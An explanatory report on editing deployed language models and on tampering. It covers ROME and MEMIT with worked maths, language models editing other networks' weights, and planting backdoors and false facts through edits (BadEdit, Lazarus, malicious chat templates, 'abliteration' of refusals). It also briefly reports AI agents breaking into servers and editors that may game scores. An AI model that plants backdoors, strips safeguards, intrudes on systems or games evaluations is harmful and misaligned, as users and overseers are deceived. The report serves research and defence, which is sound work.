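# Governing the editing of deployed AI models while guarding against tampering

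## What does it mean to edit a deployed model, and to tamper with one?

Model editing means changing a specific fact or behaviour in a finished AI model with little or no retraining. Firms that run language models may want to do this because a fact has gone out of date, a fault has turned up after release, or a customer needs the model to handle a new kind of document. Tampering is a change to a model that its responsible owner did not authorise or that its users do not know about. An editor and a tamperer may use the same tool on the same file, so rules aimed at one tend to affect the other too.

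### What a deployed model consists of

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation of it. The continuation depends on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a large model has billions of them. A February 2026 Microsoft post on hidden behaviour in language models describes a model as "large tables of numbers" plus the code that turns those numbers into answers. Developers usually train a model in stages, which the US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Pre-training on a huge body of raw text gives the model general patterns of language and most of its knowledge. Further training on sample answers, and then on people's preferences between answers, makes it a usable assistant that refuses some requests.

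After that the weights normally stay fixed, and conversations do not alter them. A deployed model is stored as a set of files containing the tables of weights, some configuration, and often a chat template, which arranges the operator's instructions and the user's messages into the format the model requires. To serve the model, an operator loads these files onto suitable hardware and runs a program that passes requests to the model and returns its answers.

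Who can edit a deployed model depends largely on who holds its files. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers, and customers send requests through a website or an API, a connection through which one program calls another. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Many people call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of these releases leave out the training data and pipeline.

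A faulty model is easier to withdraw or fix when its developer hosts it than when its weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because it cannot remove copies from other people's machines. A host can also give every customer a corrected model at once, whereas a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the downstream developers who choose to install it.

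The two kinds overlap somewhat. Many providers of closed models sell fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. The customer uploads the examples, and the provider trains a private variant and hosts it. NIST groups this service with openly available weights under the heading "model control", because both let an outsider modify a model's parameters.

### Ways to change a deployed model

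Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the safety risks of editing language models, compared methods by how many weights each adds or modifies. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might alter an open-weight model by their means, from ordinary users, who leave the weights alone, up to groups with resources comparable to the original developer's. Put together, and with retraining and the two methods that leave the weights alone added, the picture is roughly this:

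| Method | What the person does | Share of the weights | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains a new set of weights from the start | All | The developer, or a group with similar data and computing power |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains the finished model further, typically on thousands of examples | Up to 100% modified | Professional teams; skilled developers if the model is small |
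| Adapters, such as LoRA | Trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone | About 1% added for LoRA, up to 8% for other types | Skilled developers with one machine |
| Model editing | Rewrites selected weights to change a chosen fact, often from one example | At most 1% to 7% modified, depending on the method | Skilled developers who hold the weights |
| System prompt | Places standing instructions before the user's text | None | Whoever operates the application |
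| External memory | Supplies documents or stored corrections for the model to draw on | None | The operator, and anyone who can write to the store |

A customer of a closed model can make the edits in the fine-tuning and adapter rows only if the provider sells that service, and only on the provider's terms. The provider's own staff can make the edits in every row.

Some methods that researchers call editing belong in the last two rows. Youssef and colleagues identify three families of editing methods. Locate-and-edit methods find the weights associated with a fact and rewrite them. Meta-learning methods train a second network to predict the change the weights need. Memory-based methods keep the correction outside the original weights, and one of these, IKE, puts about thirty worked examples into the prompt. The best-known form of external memory is retrieval-augmented generation, in which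 software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. An operator can update such a system by replacing a document, but an intruder with access to the document store can do the same, so NIST treats control over such material as a distinct attacker capability.

The 100% figure for full fine-tuning is the share of weights that training can change, and the share it does change can be much smaller. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after a round of training and counted the unchanged weights. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6–15% unchanged, while reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers over worse ones, left 68.5–96% unchanged. The study counted a weight as unchanged if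 its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) objects to this test because the usual number format for weights has coarser steps for larger numbers, so a fixed cut-off can overcount or undercount. A recount that allows for this gives quite different ranges, 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning and 36–92% for reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged.

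The number of weights a change alters is a poor guide to its effect. In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues studied, reinforcement learning changed a small share of the weights in nearly every table. ROME, a locate-and-edit method, alters a single table in one layer and can make the model assert a new fact while leaving almost everything else intact. A system prompt changes no weights but can affect every answer.

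### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Youssef and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a language model to decide on loan applications. Suppose someone has altered the model to approve applications containing the phrase "in keeping with my late uncle's wishes". Applications without the phrase get the same decisions as before, so the bank's accuracy on past cases doesn't change, and a manager who reads through a hundred recent decisions finds nothing odd. If the model approves 97 of every 100 unqualified applicants who use the phrase, the backdoor has an attack success rate of 97%.

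According to NIST, this kind of attack is effective only if the trigger phrase is rare. In the loan example, a common phrase like "thank you for your time" would trigger hundreds of bad approvals, and someone would investigate.

Not every hidden trigger is an attack. Some developers train their own model to give a distinctive reply to a secret input so that they can recognise copies of the model later, a technique known as fingerprinting. Microsoft lists these triggers among those its backdoor scanner may miss.

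### When a change counts as tampering

The fingerprint and the loan backdoor are the same kind of change to the weights. So are correcting a minister's name and inserting a false medical claim. Youssef and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers used ROME, a method designed for updating facts, to plant misinformation such as the claim that garlic cures COVID-19. But a change isn't tampering just because the inserted content is false. Casper and colleagues discuss proposals to deliberately insert false information about hazardous procedures into models, so that anyone who extracts instructions gets useless ones. A developer who did this to its own model and disclosed it would still be editing the model, not tampering with it.

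NIST's computer-security glossary defines tampering as "an intentional but unauthorized act" that modifies a system, its intended behaviour or its data. This definition covers an employee of a closed-model provider who can access the weights but has no permission to change them, a case that Youssef and colleagues raise to dispute the idea that closed models are immune to tampering. The definition fits open-weight models less well because the original developer's licence commonly allows modification, which in effect authorises most changes in advance.

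For those models, the distinction between editing and tampering depends more on disclosure. A firm that publishes a modified model and lists its changes has edited it, but if it knowingly leaves one off the list, it has tampered with the model, at least from the point of view of the people who download it. The same is true of a provider that adjusts its hosted model to favour its own products without telling its customers. The owner's permission is no defence here, because the owner is the one concealing the change.

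Purpose also matters, but it is the hardest of these for outsiders to establish. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. The resulting model may behave much like a sabotaged one, but carelessness calls for a different response. An inspector can compare a model with its original to find which weights differ, but can't learn from this who approved the change, whom they told or what they wanted.

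### Secret alteration and the removal of safeguards

Two different problems are called tampering. In one, an intermediary secretly alters a model that other people then trust. Youssef and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which someone publishes a model on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, and claims to have fine-tuned it on a large set of news articles to improve its summaries of them. The claim may well be true, but the model also contains edits that slant its summaries towards a political view, and nobody checks whether the advertised training accounts for everything that changed. If a journalist then uses the model, readers who have never heard of it can absorb the slant.

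An intermediary can tamper with a model without changing its weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attacker who downloads a model, replaces its bundled chat template with a malicious one, and uploads the package again. Every application built on that package then inherits the backdoor. Open-weight models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution, and Casper and colleagues observe that any single participant could introduce something harmful.

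The other problem arises when the person who holds a model removes its safeguards for their own use. This is much easier with open-weight models than with closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), because a holder can reverse the safety training or delete protective code. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can be enough. It adds that researchers have demonstrated the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through its fine-tuning service. A popular technique called "abliteration" stops a model from refusing requests. Searching Hugging Face for "abliterated" returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

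In this second case, nobody deceives the holder, but third parties could be harmed. Some holders have respectable reasons for wanting fewer refusals. For example, CBS News reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026. When Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models for reverse engineering, their guardrails blocked the attempts, apparently misclassifying them as an attack, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for help with the investigation.

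NIST distinguishes two kinds of attack by the attacker's goal. An "integrity violation" makes a system work against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants, while "misuse enablement" gets around the owner's restrictions on how the system is used. Both can start with control over the model's weights.

A measure against one problem may do nothing about the other. A digital signature is a cryptographic proof that a file came from the holder of a given key and has not changed since. It lets a hospital confirm that the model it downloaded is the one the developer released. It does not stop someone from downloading the signed file, stripping out the safeguards and running the altered copy, because that person already knows the file has changed. Behavioural tests can also catch one problem and miss the other. A handful of dangerous requests will expose a model with its refusals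 removed, but the loan model with the secret phrase would pass the same test.

Protections against a model's holder can also fail against an intermediary. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data makes it harder for a holder to recover dangerous abilities, but it doesn't stop an intermediary from inserting a false fact. Developers can also train a model so that its safeguards survive further training, but Casper and colleagues report that each of these methods has prepared models for only a narrow class of attacks, and that researchers have not yet studied backdoor insertion alongside them in adversarial tests. An intermediary might still be able to insert the loan backdoor into a model that kept all its refusals under hostile fine-tuning, because the backdoor involves no dangerous request.

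The two problems overlap when someone redistributes an altered model. Tse and colleagues warn that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and release the result for people with no technical ability to download. Those people know what they are getting if the uploader labels the file "abliterated", but if its name is almost identical to the original's, the alteration is secret, and a business that installs the file in a customer-service system is a victim.

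The term "tampering" can be confusing because Casper and colleagues use it mostly to describe downstream users undoing safeguards or adding harmful capabilities. Much of the research on "tamper resistance" also focuses on those users, so its results may provide little evidence about intermediaries. This report is mainly about secret alteration by intermediaries. It discusses the removal of safeguards only where a measure affects both problems or where evidence about one might be mistaken for evidence about the other.

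## How does model editing work, and what is it worth?

Suppose an insurance company moves its head office from Leeds to York after a language model has finished training, and the model still answers "Leeds" when asked where the office is. Someone could correct the model with a method from any of the three families that Youssef and colleagues identify: memory-based, meta-learning or locate-and-edit.

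### External memory and learned editors

Memory-based methods such as SERAC, GRACE and WISE keep corrections in a store, which the model uses when a query is related to one of them. Undoing a correction can be as simple as deleting an entry. It is hard to decide which queries are related. If the test is too strict, the model answers "Leeds" again when a user rephrases the question, and if it is too loose, York appears in answers about other insurers.

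Meta-learning methods such as MEND and MALMEN need a training stage before the first edit. An engineer trains an auxiliary network on many sample edits until it can predict the change in weights that will produce a desired answer. MEND's network narrows the change that ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact would make. Editing is then quick. Youssef and colleagues cite a comparison on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 Meta model, in which ten edits took less than 7 seconds with MEND and almost 170 with MEMIT, a locate-and-edit method. The MEND figure excludes training, so MEND saves time only for an operator who makes many edits to the same model.

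### How ROME rewrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the locate-and-edit method from which MEMIT developed.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a small network, called an MLP, that ends in a matrix, a rectangular table of weights. Multiplying this matrix by one list of numbers gives another list. ROME treats the first list as a key and the second as the value stored under that key. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that any matrix can be viewed as a memory in this way. In the insurer example, the key is the list of numbers present when the model has just read the company's name. The value is the matrix's output at that point, which later layers use to produce the city.

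Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide which layer to edit. They scrambled the subject's name so that the model lost the right answer, then restored its internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. The states that mattered most were in the middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name, and edits also worked best there. Users of ROME don't normally repeat this search for every fact. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the default, layer 6, comes from averaging the tracing results over many facts.

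*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) casts doubt on the reasoning behind this step. In its experiments, the tracing result for a fact did not predict which layer would be best for editing that fact. ROME can still work without this link, but a successful edit in layer 6 is weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

Once the layer is fixed, the software runs the model on a prompt such as "The insurer's head office is in" and records the key at the last piece of the company's name. It then looks for a new value that would make the model answer "York". It finds one by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that developers also use in training, but here it adjusts only the value and leaves the weights alone. The last step is to change the matrix so that the old key leads to the new value:

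W' = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the original matrix and W' the edited one.
- k is the key for the subject, written as a column of numbers.
- v is the new value, so Wk is the old value and v − Wk is the correction that the edit has to make.
- C describes the keys already in use. It is the average of xxᵀ over the keys x that the model produces on a large sample of text, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.
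- ᵀ turns a column into a row.

The top of the fraction is a column multiplied by a row, which gives a matrix of the same size as W. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that a matrix of this form has rank one, which gives the method its name. The column holds the correction, and the row determines how much of it each key receives. The bottom of the fraction is a single number that scales the result so that k receives exactly the full correction.

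A two-dimensional example can be worked by hand. Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so W maps every key to itself, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The correction v − Wk is (−1, 1), C⁻¹k is (1, 0), and the denominator is 1. The edit therefore adds a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and W' has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying W' by (1, 0) gives (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1), but the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to give (0.6, 0.8), now gives (0, 1.4).

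The last change is an unintended side effect. It happens because (0.6, 0.8) points partly in the same direction as k, so it receives 0.6 of the correction. In a language model, the keys for two insurers from the same city may overlap in a similar way, so editing the stored location of one company's head office can affect the model's answer for the other.

ROME uses C to limit this damage. Suppose that ten out of every eleven keys in use are (0.6, 0.8) and the eleventh is (0.8, −0.6), so that C has rows of about (0.385, 0.393) and (0.393, 0.615). The same edit then moves (0.6, 0.8) only to about (0.51, 0.89), but it now also moves (0, 1) to about (0.64, 0.36). ROME has protected the common direction by disturbing a rare one more. That is usually sensible, but it makes damage most likely in things the model rarely deals with, which testers are least likely to check. Real keys have thousands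 of dimensions, which leaves far more room to avoid overlap than in this example.

### Measuring an edit

Researchers usually score edits on three measures. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalisation is the share of rephrased prompts that also get the new answer. Specificity is the degree to which unrelated answers stay the same. On GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, ROME reached 99.8% efficacy and 88.1% generalisation on the zsRE set of factual questions, so roughly one in eight rephrased questions did not get the new answer.

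Efficacy alone can be badly misleading. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on single facts, the model gave the new answer every time, but it also got nearly 90% of the questions about neighbouring subjects wrong. A model edited to place one insurer in York, for example, might then place every insurer there. The other methods they compared with ROME either made this mistake or memorised the new sentence and failed on rewordings of it.

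These neighbouring questions come from CounterFact, a benchmark in which the new "fact" is always false. Using false facts makes sense because a model can't get credit for an answer it already knew. But it also means that a standard test of methods for correcting models measures how well those methods insert errors.

Even an edit that generalises well may not cover the same fact stated in reverse. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, notes that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. The formula suggests this is because an edit attaches a new value to the key for one subject, such as Tim Cook, and a question that starts with Apple produces a different key.

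### What happens after many edits

An operator who corrects one fact will eventually want to correct another. In the two-dimensional example, the operator might repair the damage to (0.6, 0.8) with a second edit that restores its old value. With C still the identity, the formula gives a matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.64, 0.52). The key (0.6, 0.8) is right again, but the second edit has partly undone the first, so (1, 0) now gives (0.36, 0.64) instead of (0, 1).

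*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found the same thing in GPT-J. The experiments applied edits one at a time, 2,000 of them with MEMIT. Earlier edits faded, answers about neighbouring subjects got steadily worse, and at some point performance collapsed. The model forgot almost three times fewer facts with MEMIT than with ROME, though MEMIT's efficacy was lower.

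MEMIT differs from ROME in that it handles many facts in one calculation and spreads the change over several layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives its formula for the change to one layer:

Δ = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the matrix that MEMIT adds to W, K holds all the new keys side by side, and M holds the values they should have. Because C is added to KKᵀ in the last bracket, the method balances the new facts against the old ones and doesn't have to fit each new fact exactly. Applied to the single edit in the example, this formula sends (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), halfway to the target, and does half the damage to (0.6, 0.8). This may partly explain why MEMIT's efficacy was lower and its edits lasted longer. "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" reported that MEMIT could handle about a hundred times as many edits as earlier methods.

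Editing in one large batch doesn't help an operator whose corrections arrive week by week. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still lists two problems with making edits over time: the model forgets earlier edits, and it loses general abilities. In severe cases, called model collapse, the second problem leaves the model unusable. Collapse is worse than forgetting because an operator can reapply a forgotten correction but can't usefully edit a model that no longer produces sensible text.

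Newer methods work much better over long sequences of edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the recent editors it examined share a step called lifelong normalisation, which rescales the signal computed for each new fact using running statistics from all the edits so far. Removing this step made performance collapse immediately. With it in place, early edits sometimes made later ones more likely to succeed. The paper also proves that normalisation, combined with a penalty on large changes, limits the size of the updates and makes their directions increasingly close to perpendicular. In the small example, this means later corrections come to resemble the key (0, 1), which the edit to (1, 0) did not affect.

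Most of these tests check whether a model completes a fixed sentence correctly, but people give deployed models instructions. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use by measuring how well two models followed instructions that drew on edited facts after 5, 10, 20 and 40 successive edits. The edits came from a benchmark about changing several facts that share a subject, which is hard because the facts' keys nearly coincide. On Qwen2.5-7B, the paper's proposed method, RoSE, beat AlphaEdit and two methods designed for long sequences of edits, WISE and GRACE, at every length, with an overall score of 64.9% after 40 edits. On Llama-3.1-8B, RoSE led up to 20 edits, where it scored 67.3%, then fell to 59.2% at 40.

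An operator who made one correction a week would reach forty within a year. A score around 60% is far below the 99.8% that ROME achieved on single edits to GPT2-XL. The gap shows how much the older figure depends on editing one fact and asking about it in a fixed form, but it doesn't measure a decline, because the two figures come from different tests. These two models have about 7 and 8 billion weights, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is about fifteen times larger. A larger model might have more room for edits that don't overlap, but results at 8 billion weights can't show whether it does.

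### Repairs by another language model

ROME and its successors change facts of a fixed form, with a subject, a relation and an answer. Many faults don't fit this form, such as a model repeating itself endlessly. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a November 2026 blog post by Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab at MIT, describes a more flexible approach. They gave a general-purpose language model the weights of another network and a request in plain language, and the model selected which weights to change. Their experiments used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, as the editor.

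*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports two repairs, one of them to a small network that drove a simulated car. The car had run into a ramp and stalled. Astra changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

The other repair drew more attention because it involved a language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about 800 million weights. Qwen tended to repeat itself when solving mathematics problems, and 93% of its answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, hit the length limit of 32,768 tokens (pieces of words). Astra could run code and had a limited budget for testing the model on practice problems. It traced the repetition to one direction in the output of two layers and subtracted that direction, which changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33.1%. The score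 on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. The successful session lasted about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

Qwen could already solve many of these problems but seldom got as far as an answer, and Astra did not teach it any mathematics. Takehi and colleagues tried the same on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, and its score barely moved. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, gives 6.8% before editing and at most 7.7% after. Gemma's mistakes were ordinary slips in arithmetic and algebra, and the Russian report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) explains that they had no single local cause that a precise edit could remove.

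Kundu repeated the Qwen experiment with a different editor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and got an even larger gain. The score on MATH-500 rose from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1%, depending on how much practice the editor could use. But Claude changed different weights. It worked on the model's output and left the looping direction alone. It made the choice of the next token more random and adjusted the odds of two tokens, "Wait" and the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The added randomness alone accounted for about a third of the smallest gain, raising the score to about 21%. An operator can get much the same effect as this added randomness by raising the temperature, an ordinary setting that controls it, without editing anything.

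Two findings weaken the case for the Qwen repair as a demonstration of precise editing. An analysis by Pyke, cited in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), found that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports that Salloum and Ali built a conventional optimiser, without a language model, that beat Astra's repair while running Qwen fewer times. However, they designed it from the published logs of Astra's session, so Astra's diagnosis may have been worth more than its edit.

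Kundu also had Claude repair two small control networks. One was supposed to drive a car up a hill and always failed, but after a single edit it succeeded every time. The other was supposed to land a spacecraft but only hovered over the landing site, and the repair raised its success rate from 0% to 85.6%. Both repaired networks implement textbook controllers. Goworek and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had Astra write whole networks from scratch. Its networks did well at simple games, where a few explicit rules are enough to play well, but averaged only 49.6% on handwritten digits, against 82% for a method that just compares each image with the average of each digit. A language model can probably fix a network when it knows a rule for what the network should do, but most of what people want from a large model has no such rule.

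Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) set out to measure this more systematically in *WeightBench*, which has 42 tasks, including 13 repairs. A run's score lies between 0 and 1 and falls if the edit damages other abilities. A 10% drop on a separate benchmark lowers the score by a fifth. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.404 on the repairs. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, averaged 0.571 but attempted only nine. These averages are lower bounds, because runs that the monitoring software flagged for possible rule-breaking counted as zero until someone reviewed them. No editor's repair of a language model came close to one that the researchers had fitted by gradient descent. *WeightBench* forbids gradient descent, but an operator with a faulty model has no reason to accept that restriction and would often do better with conventional training.

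The benchmark also mixed difficult but possible requests with ones that no small edit can satisfy because the model never learned the required skill. The Claude models did no better than guessing at telling the two apart, and GPT-6.1-sol did worse. This may matter more to an operator than the repair scores, because an editor that can't recognise an impossible request may keep changing weights until some test score goes up.

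The editor's account of a fault needs checking too. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers but did not let it run them. It did accurate arithmetic on the weights, but it said three networks trained on pictures of fast food had learned CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles. Ahmed did not test editing, and a repair can work even if the explanation for it is wrong.

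The approach is cheap. Kundu's ten experiments cost $83.38 in Claude fees. Editing this way also takes less skill, because the person only has to describe the change they want. Wang, Lu and Li (2026) found in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* that this change can be a backdoor.

### Editing compared with retraining and lookup

The insurer's new address could instead go in a database. If the application already looks up documents before it answers, the operator can replace the old address in a minute, see who made the change, and restore the old one if the change was wrong. Other answers stay the same unless they use that document. An edit to the weights offers none of these advantages by itself, and an operator making a fortieth edit also has to worry about disturbing the previous thirty-nine. Lookup is the better choice for facts that change often or differ between customers.

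But retrieval requires a search and a longer prompt for every query, and when the search misses the right document, the model answers from its weights and outputs "Leeds" again. An edited model runs as fast as before. The correction is also part of the model file, which matters for an open-weight model because the people who download it don't get the developer's database. Editing makes most sense for a modest number of lasting corrections that should hold in every copy.

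Retraining is the most thorough remedy. A model that learns from corrected text can pick up the new address in many phrasings and contexts, including reversed ones. But no one retrains a large model to correct one address. Retraining also changes every weight, so the developer would have to test everything again. Fine-tuning costs much less, but the GPT-J result shows that doing it on a single fact can spoil answers about related facts. Developers can save corrections for the next full training run and use edits or lookup until then.

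A database can't, however, remove private data from the weights. Suppose a model has memorised someone's telephone number. The provider of a closed model can filter its answers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filter out, so its developer has to change the weights or retrain. Youssef and colleagues list removing sensitive data among the uses that researchers have found for editing, but the usual measures are poor evidence that the removal has worked. High efficacy would mean only that the model no longer gives the number in reply to the test prompts. Since edits tend not to carry over to the reversed statement, the model might still give the person's name when prompted with the number. A developer who promises deletion should therefore try hard to extract the data in other ways before claiming success.

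Behavioural faults make the best case for keeping models editable, because giving a model a document can't stop it from looping. Changing the temperature would have recovered part of Qwen's lost performance, and retraining could presumably have recovered more at much greater cost. Astra's edit recovered most of it by changing fewer than one weight in six thousand. A rule that froze the weights of deployed models would make little difference to an operator who can keep facts current with a good database, but it would take away the cheapest way to repair a fault like Qwen's. It would also leave the developer of an open-weight model with no way to remove a telephone number from the next release.

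## How can the same tools plant a backdoor?

The formula that made the model place the insurer's head office in York attaches a new value to the key for the insurer's name. The key does not have to come from a company's name; a rare phrase also produces one, and an attacker can attach a value to it that leads the model to answer "approve the loan". The edited model then behaves as before until the phrase appears, for the same reason that editing one insurer's location leaves the model's answers about most other companies unchanged.

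A trigger is harder to edit in than a fact. Questions about an insurer's head office tend to resemble one another, but a trigger has to work anywhere in any loan application. The model's internal numbers for a phrase depend partly on the text before it, so one trigger has many slightly different keys. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), which describes itself as the first work to treat planting a backdoor as an editing problem, handles this by using fifteen examples instead of one.

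### BadEdit and later methods

Li and colleagues tested BadEdit on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which also appear in the early work on ROME. The edit took 120 seconds on GPT2-XL and 380 seconds on GPT-J. On two text-classification tasks, the attack success rate was at least 99.95%. They also planted a backdoor in GPT2-XL the older way, by fine-tuning the whole model on 67,349 examples. This took more than two hours and worked about as well, but the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test fell from 44.5% to 31.6%, compared with 44.3% after the edit.

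Fine-tuning can also plant a backdoor with a small number of examples. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on fifteen examples, the backdoor worked on 74% of triggered inputs after 200 seconds of training, but the model lost a quarter of its score on the unrelated test. So the main advantage of editing over quick fine-tuning was that it did far less damage to the model's other abilities.

The backdoors also survived fine-tuning, which people often use to adapt a downloaded model to their own task. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on the full, clean training set for each classification task. The attack success rate stayed above 99.9% on GPT2-XL and fell to 85–89% on GPT-J. This persistence is plausible because clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them should do little to change the model's response to it. By comparison, none of the backdoors they had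 planted by fine-tuning kept a success rate above 44%. However, each of those was trained on only fifteen examples, so the comparison doesn't show that a backdoor fine-tuned on more data would also weaken.

BadEdit did slightly less well on a conversational task, in which the trigger was meant to make the model's replies negative. It succeeded about 97% of the time at first, and 82–84% of the time after the models were given general training in following instructions.

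These figures are now mainly of historical interest because GPT2-XL and GPT-J are old and small. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that weight-editing attacks that worked on earlier models are less effective on modern open ones. But attackers have newer methods. Wang and colleagues mention MEGen, a 2025 method for backdoors that affect generated text, and Lazarus, a November 2026 method from Microsoft Research. Lazarus changes a small number of neurons so that an AI agent, a model that acts through other software, takes malicious actions when the trigger appears.

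### False facts that need no trigger

Someone who wants to mislead every user doesn't need a trigger, because any question about the subject can bring up the false fact. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) inserted statements such as "Vaccines contain microchips" into five open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. After ROME edits, Llama 3 8B gave the false answer to 90% of direct questions about everyday subjects, and to 72% of questions that used another name for the subject, such as "immunizations". The edits were less effective on other models, and on Alpaca ROME's success rate for direct questions was only 45%.

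Chen and colleagues also tried inserting claims about obscure technical subjects. On two of the five models, ROME did better with these than with everyday claims when tested with direct questions. But the inserted claims rarely held when a question used another name for the subject, with success rates of 29% on Llama 3 8B and at most 17% on the others. A new name produces a new key, and the model's training data probably contained too little about obscure subjects for it to treat two names for the same subject as equivalent.

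The highest success rates, up to 100%, mostly came from putting the false statement in the prompt. Chen and colleagues count this as editing, but it changes no weights. Someone who downloads only the weights therefore doesn't receive the false statement, although a malicious chat template could add it to the prompt.

Chen and colleagues also inserted single stereotyped sentences, such as one saying that the poor performer in maths is female. On Llama 3 8B, ROME raised the share of biased answers to questions about the inserted gender stereotypes from 44% to 92%. One sentence about gender also made the model more biased on questions about race, religion and sexual orientation. In the 2024 abstract, they called the effect on fairness "catastrophic". In the abstract of the version published in 2026, they wrote only that one sentence can "degrade the overall fairness". The milder wording suits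 the evidence better, because each average is based on five inserted sentences.

General tests did little to reveal any of this. After ROME inserted a false fact, Llama 3 8B's scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. A genuine correction made with ROME lowered one of these scores by 2.5 points. A buyer who relies on such tests therefore can't tell an edited model from an unedited one, or a harmful edit from a useful one.

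But these tests include almost no questions about the subject of the edit. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) added questions whose answers the edit should not have changed. ROME inserted false facts into Llama 3 8B with a success rate of 99%, but only 42% of the answers to these added questions stayed the same, and on two other models only 41% and 50% did. General test scores barely changed after false facts were inserted, as Chen and colleagues had also found. (Mao and colleagues report the same pattern for biased edits, but those figures match Chen and colleagues' to the last digit, so they are not independent confirmation.) The edits were therefore hidden only from testers who asked about other subjects. WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate store, changed none of the answers to the added questions on any of the three models.

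### How far a false fact spreads

Suppose the insurer's head office is in Leeds and someone has edited a model to say it is in York. If a user asks which river runs through the insurer's head office city, a model that reasons from the false fact will answer "the Ouse", while one that doesn't will still answer "the Aire".

Mao and colleagues tested this with chains of two or more steps. On Llama 3 8B, ROME made the model accept every inserted fact when they asked about it directly, but the share of multi-step questions answered as the false facts implied rose only from 15.6% to 21.0%. On Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 16.7% to 18.3%. The scoring was also lenient, because a question counted as a success if any one of several wordings produced the expected answer. WISE raised the share from 13.3% to 47.9% on Llama 3 8B, but by only about three percentage points on Mistral 7B.

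Edits in the prompt spread further. With PokeMQA, a method designed for multi-step questions, DeepSeek-R1 reached the answer that followed from a false fact 70% of the time. The rate fell to 46% when Mao and colleagues supplied all of the test's roughly 3,000 false facts at once. An attacker would have to control the prompt to use this method, so the figure is weak evidence about a model that someone has altered and then uploaded.

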